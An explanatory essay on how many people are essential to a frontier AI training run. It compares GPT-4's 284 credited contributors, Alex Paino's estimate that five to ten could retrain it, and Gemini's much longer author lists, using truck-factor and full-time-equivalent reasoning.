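# How many people are essential to a single frontier model training run

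## What a training run involves and what it means to be essential to it

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at the time its developer releases it. Its abilities depend on its parameters, which are billions of numbers (a trillion or more in some models) that computers adjust gradually as they process a very large amount of text and other data. A training run is the continuous computation that produces one model's parameters. A frontier model's run takes weeks or months and uses thousands of specialised chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs). Few companies can pay for such a run, and they publish little about who does what in it.

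Technical reports for frontier models credit between about two hundred and several thousand people (OpenAI credited 284 for GPT-4), while engineers who run the training speak of much smaller groups. Part of the gap comes from confusing how few people could carry out a run if everyone else were absent with how few could stop one by leaving. An organisation that needs only a small team to finish a run might still be very hard to stop, because several people could fill each role.

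The second question has a political side. Rulers have always needed soldiers to obey and officials to collect taxes. Some people argue that governments and company leaders now need AI engineers in the same way, and that the engineers' power to refuse is a check on how their employers use AI. The strength of that check depends partly on how many people it takes to halt a run. If six particular people can do it, they have leverage, though their employer may also find it easy to buy off so few. If it takes three hundred, they have to organise before they can halt anything.

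### The work, in order

Textbooks such as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describe a fairly standard pipeline in which developers acquire data, pretrain a model, and then adapt it. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text and other data. Post-training covers the later stages, which turn the pretrained model into a useful assistant or agent. This outline omits much of the labour, which goes into preparing the run and keeping it going. *No Second Run* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes that labour in unusual detail. A newly formed group at the Shanghai Innovation Institute and Xinxu AI trained a 30-billion-parameter model in three months on 11.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The model competes with others of its size, not with frontier models, but a frontier run goes through much the same stages.

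Gathering and filtering the data comes first. Data engineers crawl the web, extract text from scanned documents and remove duplicates and advertisements, and researchers train small classifiers to grade what is left. Cai and colleagues built six such pipelines, with more than 30 processing stages in total, which produced 1,053 separate subsets of data. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) assigns this kind of work to research engineers because it takes sustained investigation in which people keep correcting their own mistakes. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide by Hugging Face, a company that trains open models, ranks data curation as by far the most influential part of training. Mistakes at this stage can surface weeks later. When asked for a dinner recommendation, an early version of the Shanghai model stopped mid-answer and wrote itself a multiple-choice question about whether a sentence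 made sense, because of a batch of poorly filtered synthetic questions. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with software tools, traced such faults, while people decided which to investigate first and approved the fixes.

Meanwhile, research scientists settle the design. They choose an architecture (the arrangement of calculations that turns an input into an output), an optimiser (the rule for adjusting the parameters) and the proportions of the data mixture. They rarely start from scratch. The Chinese model Kimi K2, for instance, was built on the architecture of DeepSeek-V3. The scientists then train small models, changing one thing at a time and keeping only the changes that help. Small experiments can mislead, since some effects appear only at scale. Cai and colleagues therefore ran two larger pilots, which they stopped after one and three trillion tokens. They used these to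 find faults, not to predict final scores. According to Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, an essay that draws on conversations with leaders at frontier laboratories, the group that makes final architecture and data decisions seems impossible to scale up, whereas data acquisition and the writing of evaluations are easy to spread over more people.

No single chip can hold a frontier model, so distributed-systems engineers write software that splits the model and its data across thousands of chips and keeps the chips synchronized. A team can adopt an existing package instead, but it still needs people who can find bugs in it. Megatron-LM, one of the most widely used packages, has about 93,000 lines of core code by Hugging Face's figures. The Shanghai team went through more than 130 versions of its infrastructure code and had 106 settings to keep track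 of.

Infrastructure engineers and hardware technicians then bring up the cluster, the linked machines on which the run takes place. They test it, connect it to storage and decide which jobs get which machines. This can go badly on new equipment. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which covers a family of open models, says that training started on a cluster that was not yet in regular service, and that the team later had to queue for machines with other users.

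Once the run starts, somebody has to watch it. The chips work in lockstep, so one failed GPU can bring down the whole job, and engineers then restart it from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the parameters. The amount of human work this takes varies enormously. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports hardware trouble almost every week while training on 480 GPUs, with four spare machines kept beside the sixty in use. For Salamandra, a person had to resubmit the job by hand after each error that stopped it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of pretraining at Meta, but only three needed significant manual intervention, and software handled the rest. The number of people a run needs while it is going therefore depends on how much automation other people built beforehand. Those people may have left the company by then, and their absence may not affect the run unless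 the automation breaks.

Some faults are worse because they don't stop the run. The Shanghai model is a mixture of experts, which means each token passes through only a few of its many sub-networks, and training works best when the load spreads sensibly among them. In the second pilot, two layers drifted far out of balance while the average over all layers looked normal. Agents searched the code versions and settings and traced this to a change in how the software penalised imbalance, which interacted with the optimiser. Cai and colleagues had separate teams for data, infrastructure, training and evaluation, and they write that no single team could have solved the problem alone. This complicates any head count by function, because a run can have an expert in every function and still hit a fault that none of them could solve alone.

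Post-training needs specialists in fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) and reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers). It consists of many short experiments instead of one long computation. Interconnects gives an inside account of Tülu 3, a post-training project at the research institute Ai2. More than 20 authors worked on it between mid-July and late November 2024 and evaluated about a thousand checkpoints. Curating data probably took most of the hours, since monitoring the GPUs mostly involves waiting.

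Finally, evaluation researchers build and run the tests, starting with the small experiments. Their results need interpretation. When Cai and colleagues ranked 13 checkpoints by raw test scores and again after light fine-tuning, the checkpoint in first place dropped to third and the one in sixth rose to first. A manager who read only the raw scores might have stopped the run too early.

### Four quantities

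It helps to keep four quantities apart.

- *People credited* is the number of names on a model's contributor list.
- The *smallest sufficient team* is the fewest people who could carry out the run if everyone else were absent.
- The *smallest blocking group* is the fewest people whose joint departure would stop the run until the developer replaced them.
- *Replacement time* is how long it takes to find or train someone who can do a departed person's work.

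A hypothetical team of twelve shows how the two middle quantities differ. The run has six functions (data, design, training software, cluster, post-training and evaluation), and it stops if any one of them has nobody left who knows it. Two people know each function, and nobody knows more than one. The run can continue with as few as six people, one per function, but losing two people stops it if they know the same function.

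If each person then learns a second function, so that four people know each one, the smallest sufficient team falls from six people to three, provided that some three people's pairs of functions don't overlap. Otherwise it takes four. For example, if half the staff know only pairs from the first three functions and the other half know only pairs from the last three, each half has to supply two people. Blocking the run now takes four people instead of two, because all four people who know a given function would have to leave. A contributor list would show the same twelve names before and after the cross-training.

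The same reasoning works for any project. *The Theory and Practice of Computing the Bus-Factor* (Piccolo, De Meo and colleagues, 2026) represents a project as a network that links people to the tasks they can do. If every task has to stay covered, the smallest blocking group is everyone linked to the task with the fewest people. The smallest sufficient team is a minimum set cover, the smallest group that includes at least one person for every task. It is easy to find for six functions, but no known method finds it quickly for every large organisation.

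Both calculations assume that one competent person per task is enough, which Piccolo and colleagues regard as unrealistic. They also point out that counting covered tasks misses the person who connects them. In their example of nine people and four tasks, one person works on all four tasks and each of the other eight works on one. The generalist could in theory do the project alone, but in practice nobody has the hours, and if the generalist leaves, the project splits into four pairs of people with no link between them. By common measures of task coverage, this project can lose seven or eight people before it is in danger, compared with about two by a measure that also tracks whether the tasks stay connected. Because its faults straddle teams, a frontier run probably looks more like this project than like the earlier, tidier example of twelve.

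How many people are enough also depends on what the team already has. Hugging Face estimates that two or three people could probably pretrain a model like Llama 3 today, but this assumes enough computing power, a published architecture and training software that others have debugged. Interconnects estimates that pushing the frontier takes ten times the resources of repeating well-documented work, and that two to four focused engineers could apply the methods that Tülu 3's 20-odd authors worked on. These low figures are mostly for repeating earlier work, whereas a frontier developer is by definition trying to match or pass the best existing models and cannot look up everything it needs.

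### The truck factor

Software engineers have worried about the blocking group for decades, under the name of truck factor or bus factor: the number of developers who would have to leave (or, in the joke, be hit by a truck) before a project is in serious trouble. Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, worked out a way to estimate it from the record of changes that programmers keep for their code. For every source file they score each developer's degree of authorship:

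DOA = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)

FA is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise, DL is the number of changes the developer made to it, and AC is the number of changes other people made. A developer counts as an author of the file if their score is at least 3.293 and exceeds three quarters of the highest score for that file. The program then repeatedly removes the developer who is an author of the most files, until fewer than half of the files still have an author. The truck factor is the number of developers removed.

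Avelino and colleagues estimated the truck factor of 133 popular open-source projects and found that it was one or two in 65 per cent of them. Linux had the highest, at 57. The web library Backbone had 248 developers, but only six qualified as an author of any file. *A Global Author-Identity Map for the World of Code* (2026) covers 190 million projects and finds that a single developer made at least half the changes in 96 per cent of them, though most of those are small projects that only ever had one contributor.

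These numbers depend heavily on the counting rules. Homebrew, a program that installs other programs, had a truck factor of 250 when Avelino and colleagues counted the thousands of short installation recipes that outsiders had sent in, and 2 without them. In the World of Code data, one person with several email addresses can look like several developers. Merging the duplicates raised the share of projects in which one developer made at least half the changes from 90 to 96 per cent, and the share with only one developer from 64 to 84 per cent. The definition of stalling also matters. In the twelve-person team before cross-training, two departures stop the run. If the run stopped only when more than half the functions had nobody left, as in Avelino and colleagues' rule for files, eight people would have to leave. The strict rule seems closer to the truth for a training run, because a run without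 working training software produces no model, while an orphaned source file may never need to be changed again.

Avelino and colleagues also asked developers whether losing the people identified would mean trouble. Of the 62 projects with usable answers, developers agreed in 24, partly agreed in six, and disagreed in 27. In 21 of those 27, they said somebody else could take over. One developer noted that the key people were paid employees and that the project would just hire others. These developers were talking about replacement time, which matters because a blocking group of two means little if two new people can learn the job in a week.

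Open-source projects do find successors, but less often than those answers might suggest. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) followed 1,932 popular projects. Of these, 315 lost their core developers, and 128 of those survived because new core developers took over. *Myth* (Nourry, Kondo and colleagues, 2024) did the same for 36,464 projects, most of them less famous. About 90 per cent had lost their whole core team at least once, and only 27 per cent of those attracted a new core developer. It is hard to know how far these findings apply to an AI company. Volunteers drift away from software that few people use, and nobody is obliged to rescue it. A company halfway through a very expensive run has a strong reason to rescue it, and can pay people to do so. On the other hand, a newcomer to an open-source project can read all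 the code beforehand, whereas hardly anyone outside a frontier laboratory has seen its training system.

### Why contributor lists are weak evidence

A record of code changes shows who changed what, but it misses a good deal. *Bus Factor In Practice* (Jabrayilzade and Tüzün, 2022) surveyed 269 engineers about how knowledge spreads in software teams, and added code reviews and meetings to its estimates because change records leave both out. *Invisible Labor* (2025) makes a similar point about the communication and team-building that hold open-source projects together. A contributor list is often just names, so it shows much less than a record of code changes.

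Each laboratory sets its own rule for who is listed as a contributor. Some reports have a top tier of core contributors, but the criteria for that tier vary by laboratory. Cai and colleagues list 59 people alphabetically, without roles. Differences in length between two such lists may therefore reflect the companies' crediting practices more than their training runs.

BLOOM has one of the more informative contributor lists. BigScience, an open collaboration, built this 176-billion-parameter model on a French public supercomputer. More than 1,200 people registered, and hundreds contributed directly to something the project released. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) names 35 major contributors and then sorts people into nine categories: dataset, tokenization (cutting text into tokens), prompt engineering, architecture and objective, engineering, evaluation and interpretability, broader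 impacts, applications, and organization. Engineering, the category nearest to the run itself, has 28 names, and architecture and objective has 22. Four people appear in both, and Teven Le Scao appears in six of the nine categories, so adding up the categories would count some people several times. Applications and broader impacts also have long lists, but the computation could have gone ahead without most of that work.

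BLOOM may not have needed all 28 of its credited engineers. Credit shows that a person took part, but not that nobody else could have done the same work. Perhaps any 20 of the 28 could have managed, or perhaps one of them understood some piece of the software that the other 27 did not. Some credited work may not have been needed. Interconnects lists the habit of forcing individual teammates' contributions into the final model as one way a training project can fail, which suggests that large teams are prone to it.

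The lists also don't show how much each person worked, which could be anything from an afternoon to a year of full-time work. The usual way to account for this is to count full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is the work of one person employed full time for the length of the project. If the 28 engineers had each worked on BLOOM one day in a five-day week, their work would have totaled 5.6 FTEs. Published lists rarely include the hours needed to calculate FTEs, and even an exact figure wouldn't identify the blocking group, because a person who works on a run one day a week may still be the only one who can repair it.

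## GPT-4, from 284 credited contributors to an estimate of five to ten

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) leaves out the model's size, its hardware, the training method and how OpenAI assembled the data, citing competition and safety. It ends with several pages of credits, sorted by function, with job titles for the people at the top. Learning-AI's *Glimpse into OpenAI Org from GPT4* (2023), a blog post from the same month, counted 815 credits shared among 284 people.

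In April 2025 Alex Paino, one of the 284 people credited on GPT-4, estimated that five to ten people could now train it again. Both numbers may well be right. The 284 include lawyers, product managers and people who tested the model for anywhere from an afternoon to a year. Paino's five to ten would only have to repeat a run that had already worked, and they could use everything OpenAI had built since. The credits are detailed enough to estimate how much of the gap comes from each difference.

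### Who worked on the pretraining run

Most of the credits are for work other than pretraining. Other sections cover long context (handling longer inputs), vision, reinforcement learning, evaluation and deployment, and the lists after them cover legal work, finance, communications and on-call support. The pretraining section names 18 core contributors, each with a title, and then lists people under six functions. These six lists contain 107 credits for 68 different people, including all 18 core contributors. The 68 are just under a quarter of the 284.

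| Function | People | Core contributors among them | People on none of the other five lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cluster scaling | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Data | 36 | 5 | 27 |
| Distributed training infrastructure | 14 | 11 | 0 |
| Hardware correctness | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| Optimization and architecture | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Training run babysitting | 24 | 15 | 2 |
| All credits | 107 | 45 | 46 |
| Different people | 68 | 18 | 46 |

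OpenAI doesn't define the functions, but their names are fairly clear. Cluster scaling means adding machines to the supercomputer and making sure the network, storage and scheduling still work at the new size. Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, helped with this. OpenAI thanks it for infrastructure design and management but doesn't name anyone, so the ten people in the table are an undercount.

The data group found, cleaned and mixed the text. It has the longest list by far, and some of its members were probably not engineers. Che Chang and Sheila Dunning, for example, also appear on the list for legal work. GPT-4's training data included material licensed from other companies, so Chang and Dunning may have worked on the contracts.

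Distributed training infrastructure is the software that runs the model across the cluster. Hardware correctness means that the chips compute the right answers. A faulty chip can return a wrong number without crashing, and the error then spreads into the parameters. Engineers can catch this by, for example, running the same calculation on several chips and comparing the results.

The optimisation and architecture group chose the architecture and the optimiser. Nobody can afford to tune these by trial and error on a run of GPT-4's size, so OpenAI developed methods that behave predictably as a model grows. Researchers trained small models and measured their loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text, on OpenAI's own code, which they had kept out of the training data. They then fitted a curve:

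L(C) = aC^b + c

C is the amount of computation used in training. The constants a and b come from the small runs (b is negative, so the loss falls as C grows), and c is the loss that would remain no matter how much computation was used. The curve predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its computation. Researchers made the forecast shortly after the run started, without using any of its partial results. Because of this method, the group did much of its work before the run, and the people watching the run had some idea of what the final loss should be.

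The 24 people listed under "training run babysitting" watched the run. They presumably followed the loss, restarted the job after failures and tracked down the causes. They included everyone on the distributed-training and hardware-correctness lists and 15 of the 18 core contributors. The three exceptions were the supercomputing lead and the managers of the optimisation and dataset teams. Only one of the ten cluster people and nine of the 36 data people babysat the run. Once under way, the run therefore seems to have depended on about two dozen people, most of whom had written the software it ran on. The data and cluster groups had probably finished much of their work by then.

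The categories miss some kinds of influence. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, is on none of the six lists. OpenAI put him under "additional contributions", along with Sam Altman, the chief executive. It's hard to believe that neither affected the run.

### Three people, or eight

Judged by these lists alone, the smallest team that covers all six functions has three people. It can't be smaller because nobody is on more than one of the lists for cluster scaling, hardware correctness, and optimisation and architecture. One such team is Mateusz Litwin, credited for cluster scaling, distributed training and babysitting; Shantanu Jain, for data, distributed training, hardware correctness and babysitting; and Jakub Pachocki, for distributed training, optimisation and babysitting. They are one of 506 trios on the lists that cover all six functions.

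Three people could not have trained GPT-4, partly because they would not have had enough time. Being on the data list also doesn't mean Jain could have replaced the other 35 people on it, some of whom may have spent months on a single source of text.

The six functions are also very broad. Phil Tillet was the lead for Triton, OpenAI's language for writing fast GPU programs, but the only one of the six lists he appears on is babysitting. A trio can therefore cover all six lists without including anyone who knows Triton well. If each core contributor's title were instead a separate function that only its holder could perform, the smallest sufficient team would rise from three to 17 (Jain and Chris Hesse share a title, so either would do), and the smallest blocking group would fall to one. This assumption is too strict, since OpenAI had vice leads for optimisation and for architecture and data,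 who could presumably have stood in for the leads. But changing only the definition of a function moves the answer from three to 17, which is a good reason not to trust either figure.

The same method as before gives a smallest blocking group of eight people, because hardware correctness has the shortest list of contributors. The true number could be lower if one of the eight had unique knowledge. All eight also babysat the run, and six worked on the distributed-training software, so their departure would have damaged more than one function.

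On the other hand, people outside the list could have taken over. The credits for GPT-4's vision work, repeated in OpenAI's *GPT‑4V(ision) technical work and authors*, list four people for hardware correctness: Oleg Boiko, Trevor Cai, Michael Petrov and Alethea Power. Only Petrov is also on the pretraining list for that function. Merging the two lists raises the number of people with hardware-correctness experience from eight to 11, and merging the babysitting lists raises the number with babysitting experience from 24 to 29. OpenAI might also have borrowed engineers from Microsoft.

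Besides, losing every hardware specialist might not have stopped the run. The computation could have continued for a while with nobody checking for silent errors, and it might have finished with a slightly worse model, or a ruined one. Losing everyone who could restart the job would have stopped it at the next serious failure. Although the eight names are the fewest under any heading, those people may not have been the most essential to the run.

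### Turning names into working time

The credits don't show how much anyone worked. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) had to estimate this to calculate a model's staff costs in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*. They multiplied the number of contributors by the share of a full-time job each spent on the model, by annual pay and by the length of the project.

The researchers assumed that the average contributor worked between 5 and 80 per cent of a full-time job, with 90 per cent confidence and a median of 20 per cent. For GPT-4, the median gives 284 × 0.20, or about 57 full-time equivalents. The bottom of the range gives 14 and the top gives 227. The range is wide because the researchers based it on the type and number of contributors and their own judgement, not on records of hours worked.

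Even the figure of 57 FTEs depends on how one reads the range. Cottier and colleagues used a log-normal distribution, whose long tail of high values puts its mean well above its median. If the range expresses uncertainty about the average contributor, 57 is the right middle estimate. If it describes how much contributors differ, with a few working nearly full time and many doing very little, the expected total is the number of people times the mean of about 29 per cent, or around 81 FTEs. The second reading seems more natural for a list that runs from the overall lead of pretraining to people who helped with the launch, although the method was meant for estimating costs, which doesn't require choosing between the two readings.

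Cottier and colleagues estimated median total pay at $330,000 a year, including equity, taxes and benefits. At that rate, 57 FTEs cost about $19 million a year. Across the four models they studied (GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B), research and development staff accounted for 29 to 49 per cent of development costs, or roughly a fifth to a third without equity. Gemini Ultra was at the top of the range, partly because its author list was very long. For that list, they assumed a different workload for each tier of credit.

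They also compared GPT-4 with GPT-3. By their count, reported contributors rose from 25 to 284, about 11-fold, while the cost of the hardware used over the whole development rose from $4 million to $90 million, about 22-fold. The staff share of the total cost hardly changed. If each of GPT-3's 25 contributors worked 20 per cent of full time, they would come to only five FTEs, which seems low for the largest language model of its time. A short list probably leaves out people with small roles, so the average contributor on it did more. Some of the increase in contributors may therefore reflect more generous crediting, or work such as product launches and safety testing that GPT-3 had less of.

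Applying the 20 per cent to the pretraining lists alone would be a mistake, because it would turn 68 people into 14 FTEs. That is fewer than the 18 core contributors, several of whom were surely working on GPT-4 most of the time. If all 18 worked full time and the other 50 averaged 20 per cent, the total would be 28 FTEs. This is a guess, but a figure in the twenties or thirties seems more believable than 14 for a project that had to build much of its own software. Neither total includes operations staff or data-centre employees, whom Cottier and colleagues excluded.

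### GPT-4.5 and the cost of a new run

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and described it as its largest and most knowledgeable model yet (OpenAI, 2025). In April the company published a recording of Altman questioning three people who had worked on it. Paino had led the machine-learning side of pretraining, Amin Tootoonchian was OpenAI's chief system architect, and Daniel Selsam was a researcher. All three are on GPT-4's pretraining lists, Paino and Tootoonchian as core contributors. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a machine-made summary, quotes much of what they said, with some transcription errors (such as "code design" for "co-design").

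They had started about two years earlier, when they knew a large new cluster was coming. They aimed for a model ten times smarter than GPT-4, though it is unclear exactly what that means. Preparation began about a year before the run and included several large trial runs. According to the consultancy Timewell, these trials started from a configuration OpenAI knew to be stable and tested whether new techniques kept working as the scale grew. For six to nine months before the launch, the machine-learning and systems teams designed the model together so that its architecture would suit the machines.

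The new run inherited a good deal but could not reuse GPT-4's software unchanged. No single cluster had enough computing power, so the team had to spread the run over more than one. Tootoonchian said this forced them to change how the system managed its state, meaning the parameters and other information that must survive a failure and stay consistent across machines. The team had to bring many separate pieces of work together in a short time.

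Larger runs also have more failures. OpenAI has not published its failure rates, but if each chip broke down once in a thousand days on average, a cluster of 10,000 chips would have about ten breakdowns a day and a cluster of 100,000 would have about a hundred. The speakers said that they saw new kinds of failure as well as more failures. Failure rates were worst early in the run, when the hardware was new and the team did not yet understand its faults, and fell a lot later. Unless software handles most failures, the team has to grow with the cluster.

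OpenAI started the run before fixing every problem, because waiting would have delayed it too long. At first the run was so slow that it was expected to take about two years. Engineers kept improving the system during training, and the estimate came down. They also watched the loss and other signals, which were so noisy that one speaker compared interpreting them to reading tea leaves. About half of what looked alarming turned out to be fine.

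One bug took a long time to find. It crashed the run rarely, perhaps once in every hundred or thousand steps, and would have been easy to ignore. There were several other faults with apparently different symptoms, and the team discussed possible causes and voted on which was most likely. The correct answer, which got the fewest votes, was a bug in torch.sum, a function that adds up numbers in the open-source library PyTorch. OpenAI mostly used its own Triton programs for heavy calculations and PyTorch for minor ones, and its run happened to reach PyTorch code that most users never touch. An engineer read through the code and fixed the faulty line, and the other faults went away too.

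It is hard to say how many people were needed to find this bug. One engineer found it, and could in principle have been the only person looking. But nobody knew beforehand who would find it, and the vote suggests that the team as a whole thought the cause was something else. A much smaller team might have taken longer to find the bug or lived with the crashes. This is one reason a new run tends to have more people than any single problem turns out to need.

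Altman said that GPT-4.5 had taken hundreds of people and "almost all of OpenAI's effort". Some press coverage attached the remark to GPT-4, but the words Deciphr AI quotes are about GPT-4.5. The mistake changes little, since GPT-4's 284 contributors also number in the hundreds. Like a contributor list, the remark is about how many people OpenAI used, and Altman did not say that the run needed that many.

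Tootoonchian said the GPT-4.5 system was at the edge of what the team could keep up with, and that another tenfold increase in scale would need better fault tolerance so that people would not have to keep the run going themselves. Automating that work would shift labour from monitoring the run to building the automation beforehand, which may need rarer skills.

Developers can also improve models without larger pretraining runs. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* estimates that OpenAI spent around $200 million on pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million on its post-training. Newer reasoning techniques, which use reinforcement learning to teach a model to work through problems, let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. Epoch AI adds that the total cost of development didn't necessarily fall, because the new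 methods need more computing power for experiments. Staffing could easily shift in the same way, with fewer people needed to keep one enormous run going and more needed to work out what to train.

### Five to ten people to repeat GPT-4

In the same conversation, Paino estimated that retraining GPT-4 would take five to ten people. Windows Central's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is no longer "compute-constrained"* reports the estimate and his main evidence for it, GPT-4o. Paino described GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, as a model of GPT-4's calibre trained with methods from the GPT-4.5 research programme, and said its training run "actually took a much smaller number of people".

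A team that repeats GPT-4 inside OpenAI inherits nearly everything that made the original difficult:

- software that has already trained a much larger model, with the bugs that the larger run exposed already fixed
- a finished dataset, or at least the pipelines and licences to rebuild it
- known answers about the architecture, the optimiser and the data mixture, and a record of what the loss should look like at each stage
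- a working cluster with more than enough capacity, whose common faults the staff already understand

The 2023 credits give a rough idea of how much work this removes. Of the 68 people on the pretraining lists, 44 did not babysit the run, and each of them is credited for only one function: 27 for data, nine for cluster scaling, and eight for optimisation and architecture. A repeat would need very little new work in these areas. The other 24 babysat the run, and they include everyone who worked on the distributed-training software or on hardware correctness. With better software and a familiar cluster, five to ten people could quite plausibly do what those 24 did.

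The fall from 284 to between five and ten is less dramatic than it sounds. About three quarters of the names drop out because they had no pretraining credit, and most of the remaining reduction comes from inheriting finished work. Only the last step, from 24 to between five and ten, comes from people running the training more efficiently. Even that comparison is loose, because 24 is everyone who took part and Paino was estimating a minimum.

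The low end of the estimate is close to the minimum needed to monitor the run around the clock. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes a little over four people working 40 hours each. A team of five could have about one person watching the run, with almost no time for anything else, and a team of ten could have two. Five might be comfortable if software can handle most failures and wake somebody for the rest, but otherwise they would be exhausted within weeks.

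Paino was answering casually, with no particular reason to be cautious, and didn't say what he was counting. He led pretraining, so he may not have been thinking of post-training, or of the evaluation and safety testing that come before a release. The credits for GPT-4's reinforcement learning list 12 people under "flagship training runs" alone, and only three of them (Greg Brockman, Kyle Kosic and Roger Jiang) had also babysat the pretraining run. He is very unlikely to have counted the technicians who look after the machines. Still, he had worked on both GPT-4 and its successors, so he is about as well placed to judge as anyone.

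The GPT-4o run makes the estimate more credible because it actually happened, but it supports a weaker claim than "five to ten". Paino gave no number for that run, and "much smaller" than hundreds could mean 50. GPT-4o was also more than a copy of GPT-4. It took in and produced speech as well as text, and it handled images, so OpenAI must have needed people for those parts, whether or not they worked on the run Paino had in mind. *GPT-4o System Card* (Hurst, Lerer and colleagues, 2024) has correspondingly long credits. It lists core contributors alphabetically by first name, and there are already 57 by the time it reaches Dimitris Tsipras, while GPT-4's pretraining section had 18 in total. Judging by the lists, GPT-4o would seem to have been harder to staff than GPT-4, but Paino remembers the opposite.

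GPT-4o used methods from the GPT-4.5 programme, and OpenAI describes GPT-4.5 as building on GPT-4o. This makes it difficult to attribute each person's work to a single run. The engineers who improved the training software for GPT-4.5 also reduced the labour needed for GPT-4o, though they may never have worked on that run.

A repeat here means reaching a level of ability that somebody has already reached, possibly by better methods. Selsam pointed out that just knowing someone else has done a thing makes it "immensely easier". Other companies also learned from GPT-4 that it could be done, but they didn't get the software, data or settings, so Paino's figure doesn't apply to them. It also wouldn't apply to five to ten people who left OpenAI and started again with rented machines, because they would have to rebuild whatever they couldn't remember, even though they would remember a great deal.

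A team training a new model has no such answers for the parts that are new. It doesn't know which techniques will keep working at the larger scale, what the final loss will be (though a scaling curve helps predict it), or which rarely used code the run will be the first to execute. A GPT-4-level model was also no longer a frontier model by April 2025. Paino's estimate is therefore of the smallest team that could reproduce an old frontier model, and it doesn't apply to advancing the current frontier.

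The estimate of five to ten is also not the size of a blocking group, meaning a group whose departure would make the run impossible. If any five of the 24 people who babysat GPT-4 could repeat the run, 20 of them would have to leave to prevent it. In general, if any k of n qualified people are enough, the smallest blocking group is n − k + 1, so a run that needs fewer people is harder to stop. In November 2023, most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave. A walkout on that scale would very likely have delayed the company's next frontier model. If Paino is right, though, OpenAI could still have trained another GPT-4 in 2025 after a walkout that left as few as ten of the right people.

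## Gemini, a very long author list and a pretraining group of 150 to 200

Google announced its first Gemini models in December 2023, nine months after OpenAI released GPT-4. Their technical report, *Gemini* (2023), lists more than four times as many contributors as OpenAI's. Later lists are longer, and the July 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 names more than 3,000 people. Google's pretraining leads describe much smaller groups. Sebastian Borgeaud has said that 150 to 200 people work on pretraining day to day, and Vlad Feinberg remembers about five people taking turns to look after one run.

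Borgeaud was talking about Gemini 3 and Feinberg about Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the smaller figures are not counts of people from a single list. They come from the same company, though, which makes them easier to compare than figures from two rival laboratories.

### Who is on the list

Google grouped Gemini's contributors mostly by how much they did and stated an area of work only for the leads, whereas OpenAI grouped GPT-4's contributors by the work they did.

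| Tier | Names | Google's description |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini leads | 34 | Responsible for a sub-team throughout the project |
| Gemini app leads | 44 | The same, for the chatbot built on the models |
| Core contributors | about 710 | Significant impact throughout the project |
| Contributors | about 550 | Partially involved |
| Programme leads and overall leads | 11 | Organisation or technical direction of the whole effort |

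That makes about 1,350 names, a few of which appear twice. Cottier and colleagues counted 941, including 428 plain contributors. They probably used an earlier version of the report, from before Google added the staff of the Gemini app. If so, the list grew by about 400 names, or 43 per cent, although the app used the same pretrained models.

Judging by their titles, 17 of the 34 Gemini leads worked in areas close to pretraining: two on text, three on vision, one on audio, three on data, four on infrastructure, and four on the codebase and parallelism, which means splitting the model across chips. The other 17 led work such as fine-tuning, safety, evaluation, product and operations. GPT-4's pretraining section had 18 core contributors, so the two companies may have organised the work into a similar number of senior roles. Gemini's 710 core contributors, who include Google co-founder Sergey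 Brin, are listed in random order without roles, so it's hard to infer more from the list.

The lowest tier, plain contributors, includes four people who helped write the software Gemini depended on. Adam Paszke and Peter Hawkins worked on JAX, in which Google wrote Gemini's training program. Parker Schuh and Brennan Saeta worked on Pathways, which together with JAX allowed a single program to direct the whole run. Presumably they had done most of the relevant work before Gemini began, so they spent little time on Gemini itself. But if the run had hit a deep fault in JAX or Pathways, they would have been among the few people who knew the code well enough to fix it quickly. The tiers reflect involvement in the project, and a person with little involvement can still be very hard to replace.

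The run also relied on people who aren't in any tier of the 1,350-name list. The acknowledgements list twelve teams without naming their members, including the JAX team, the team behind the XLA compiler (which translates the training program into instructions for the chips) and site reliability engineers, who keep large computer systems running.

### What one per cent of a job does to the estimate

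To estimate labour from the author list, Cottier and colleagues used the same method as for GPT-4, except that they assumed Gemini's 428 plain contributors each spent about 1 per cent of a full-time job on the project instead of 20 per cent. One per cent is two or three working days a year.

Counting each of the 428 as 1 per cent of a full-time job gives about four FTEs, and counting each as 20 per cent gives 86. At the researchers' median pay of $330,000, the difference is about $27 million a year. The higher tiers were assigned larger shares of a job, and the total depends even more on those shares. The table shows the total for all 941 people on the list under three illustrative shares for the other 513.

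| Share of a full-time job for the other 513 | Total FTEs, plain contributors at 1% | Total FTEs, plain contributors at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 107 | 188 |
| 50% | 261 | 342 |
| 80% | 415 | 496 |

Moving across a row changes the total by about 81 FTEs, and moving down a column changes it by about 308. Almost all of the 513 are core contributors, and Google's phrase "throughout the project" suggests that many of them spent most of their time on Gemini. But someone can have a significant impact throughout a project by working on it one day a week.

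Cottier and colleagues thought their estimate for Gemini might still be too high, and they considered its staff share, 49 per cent of development costs, unusual for a frontier model. The share is high partly because Google trains on chips of its own design, which cost it less than bought ones, so staff make up a larger share of the total.

### Why the lists keep growing

Gemini was trained on text, images, audio and video together, and each of these needs its own data, evaluations and specialists. GPT-4 took in images too, but OpenAI credited vision in a separate section. The Gemini report also names several parts of Google that contributed, including Google DeepMind, Google Research, Cloud and the team behind Assistant.

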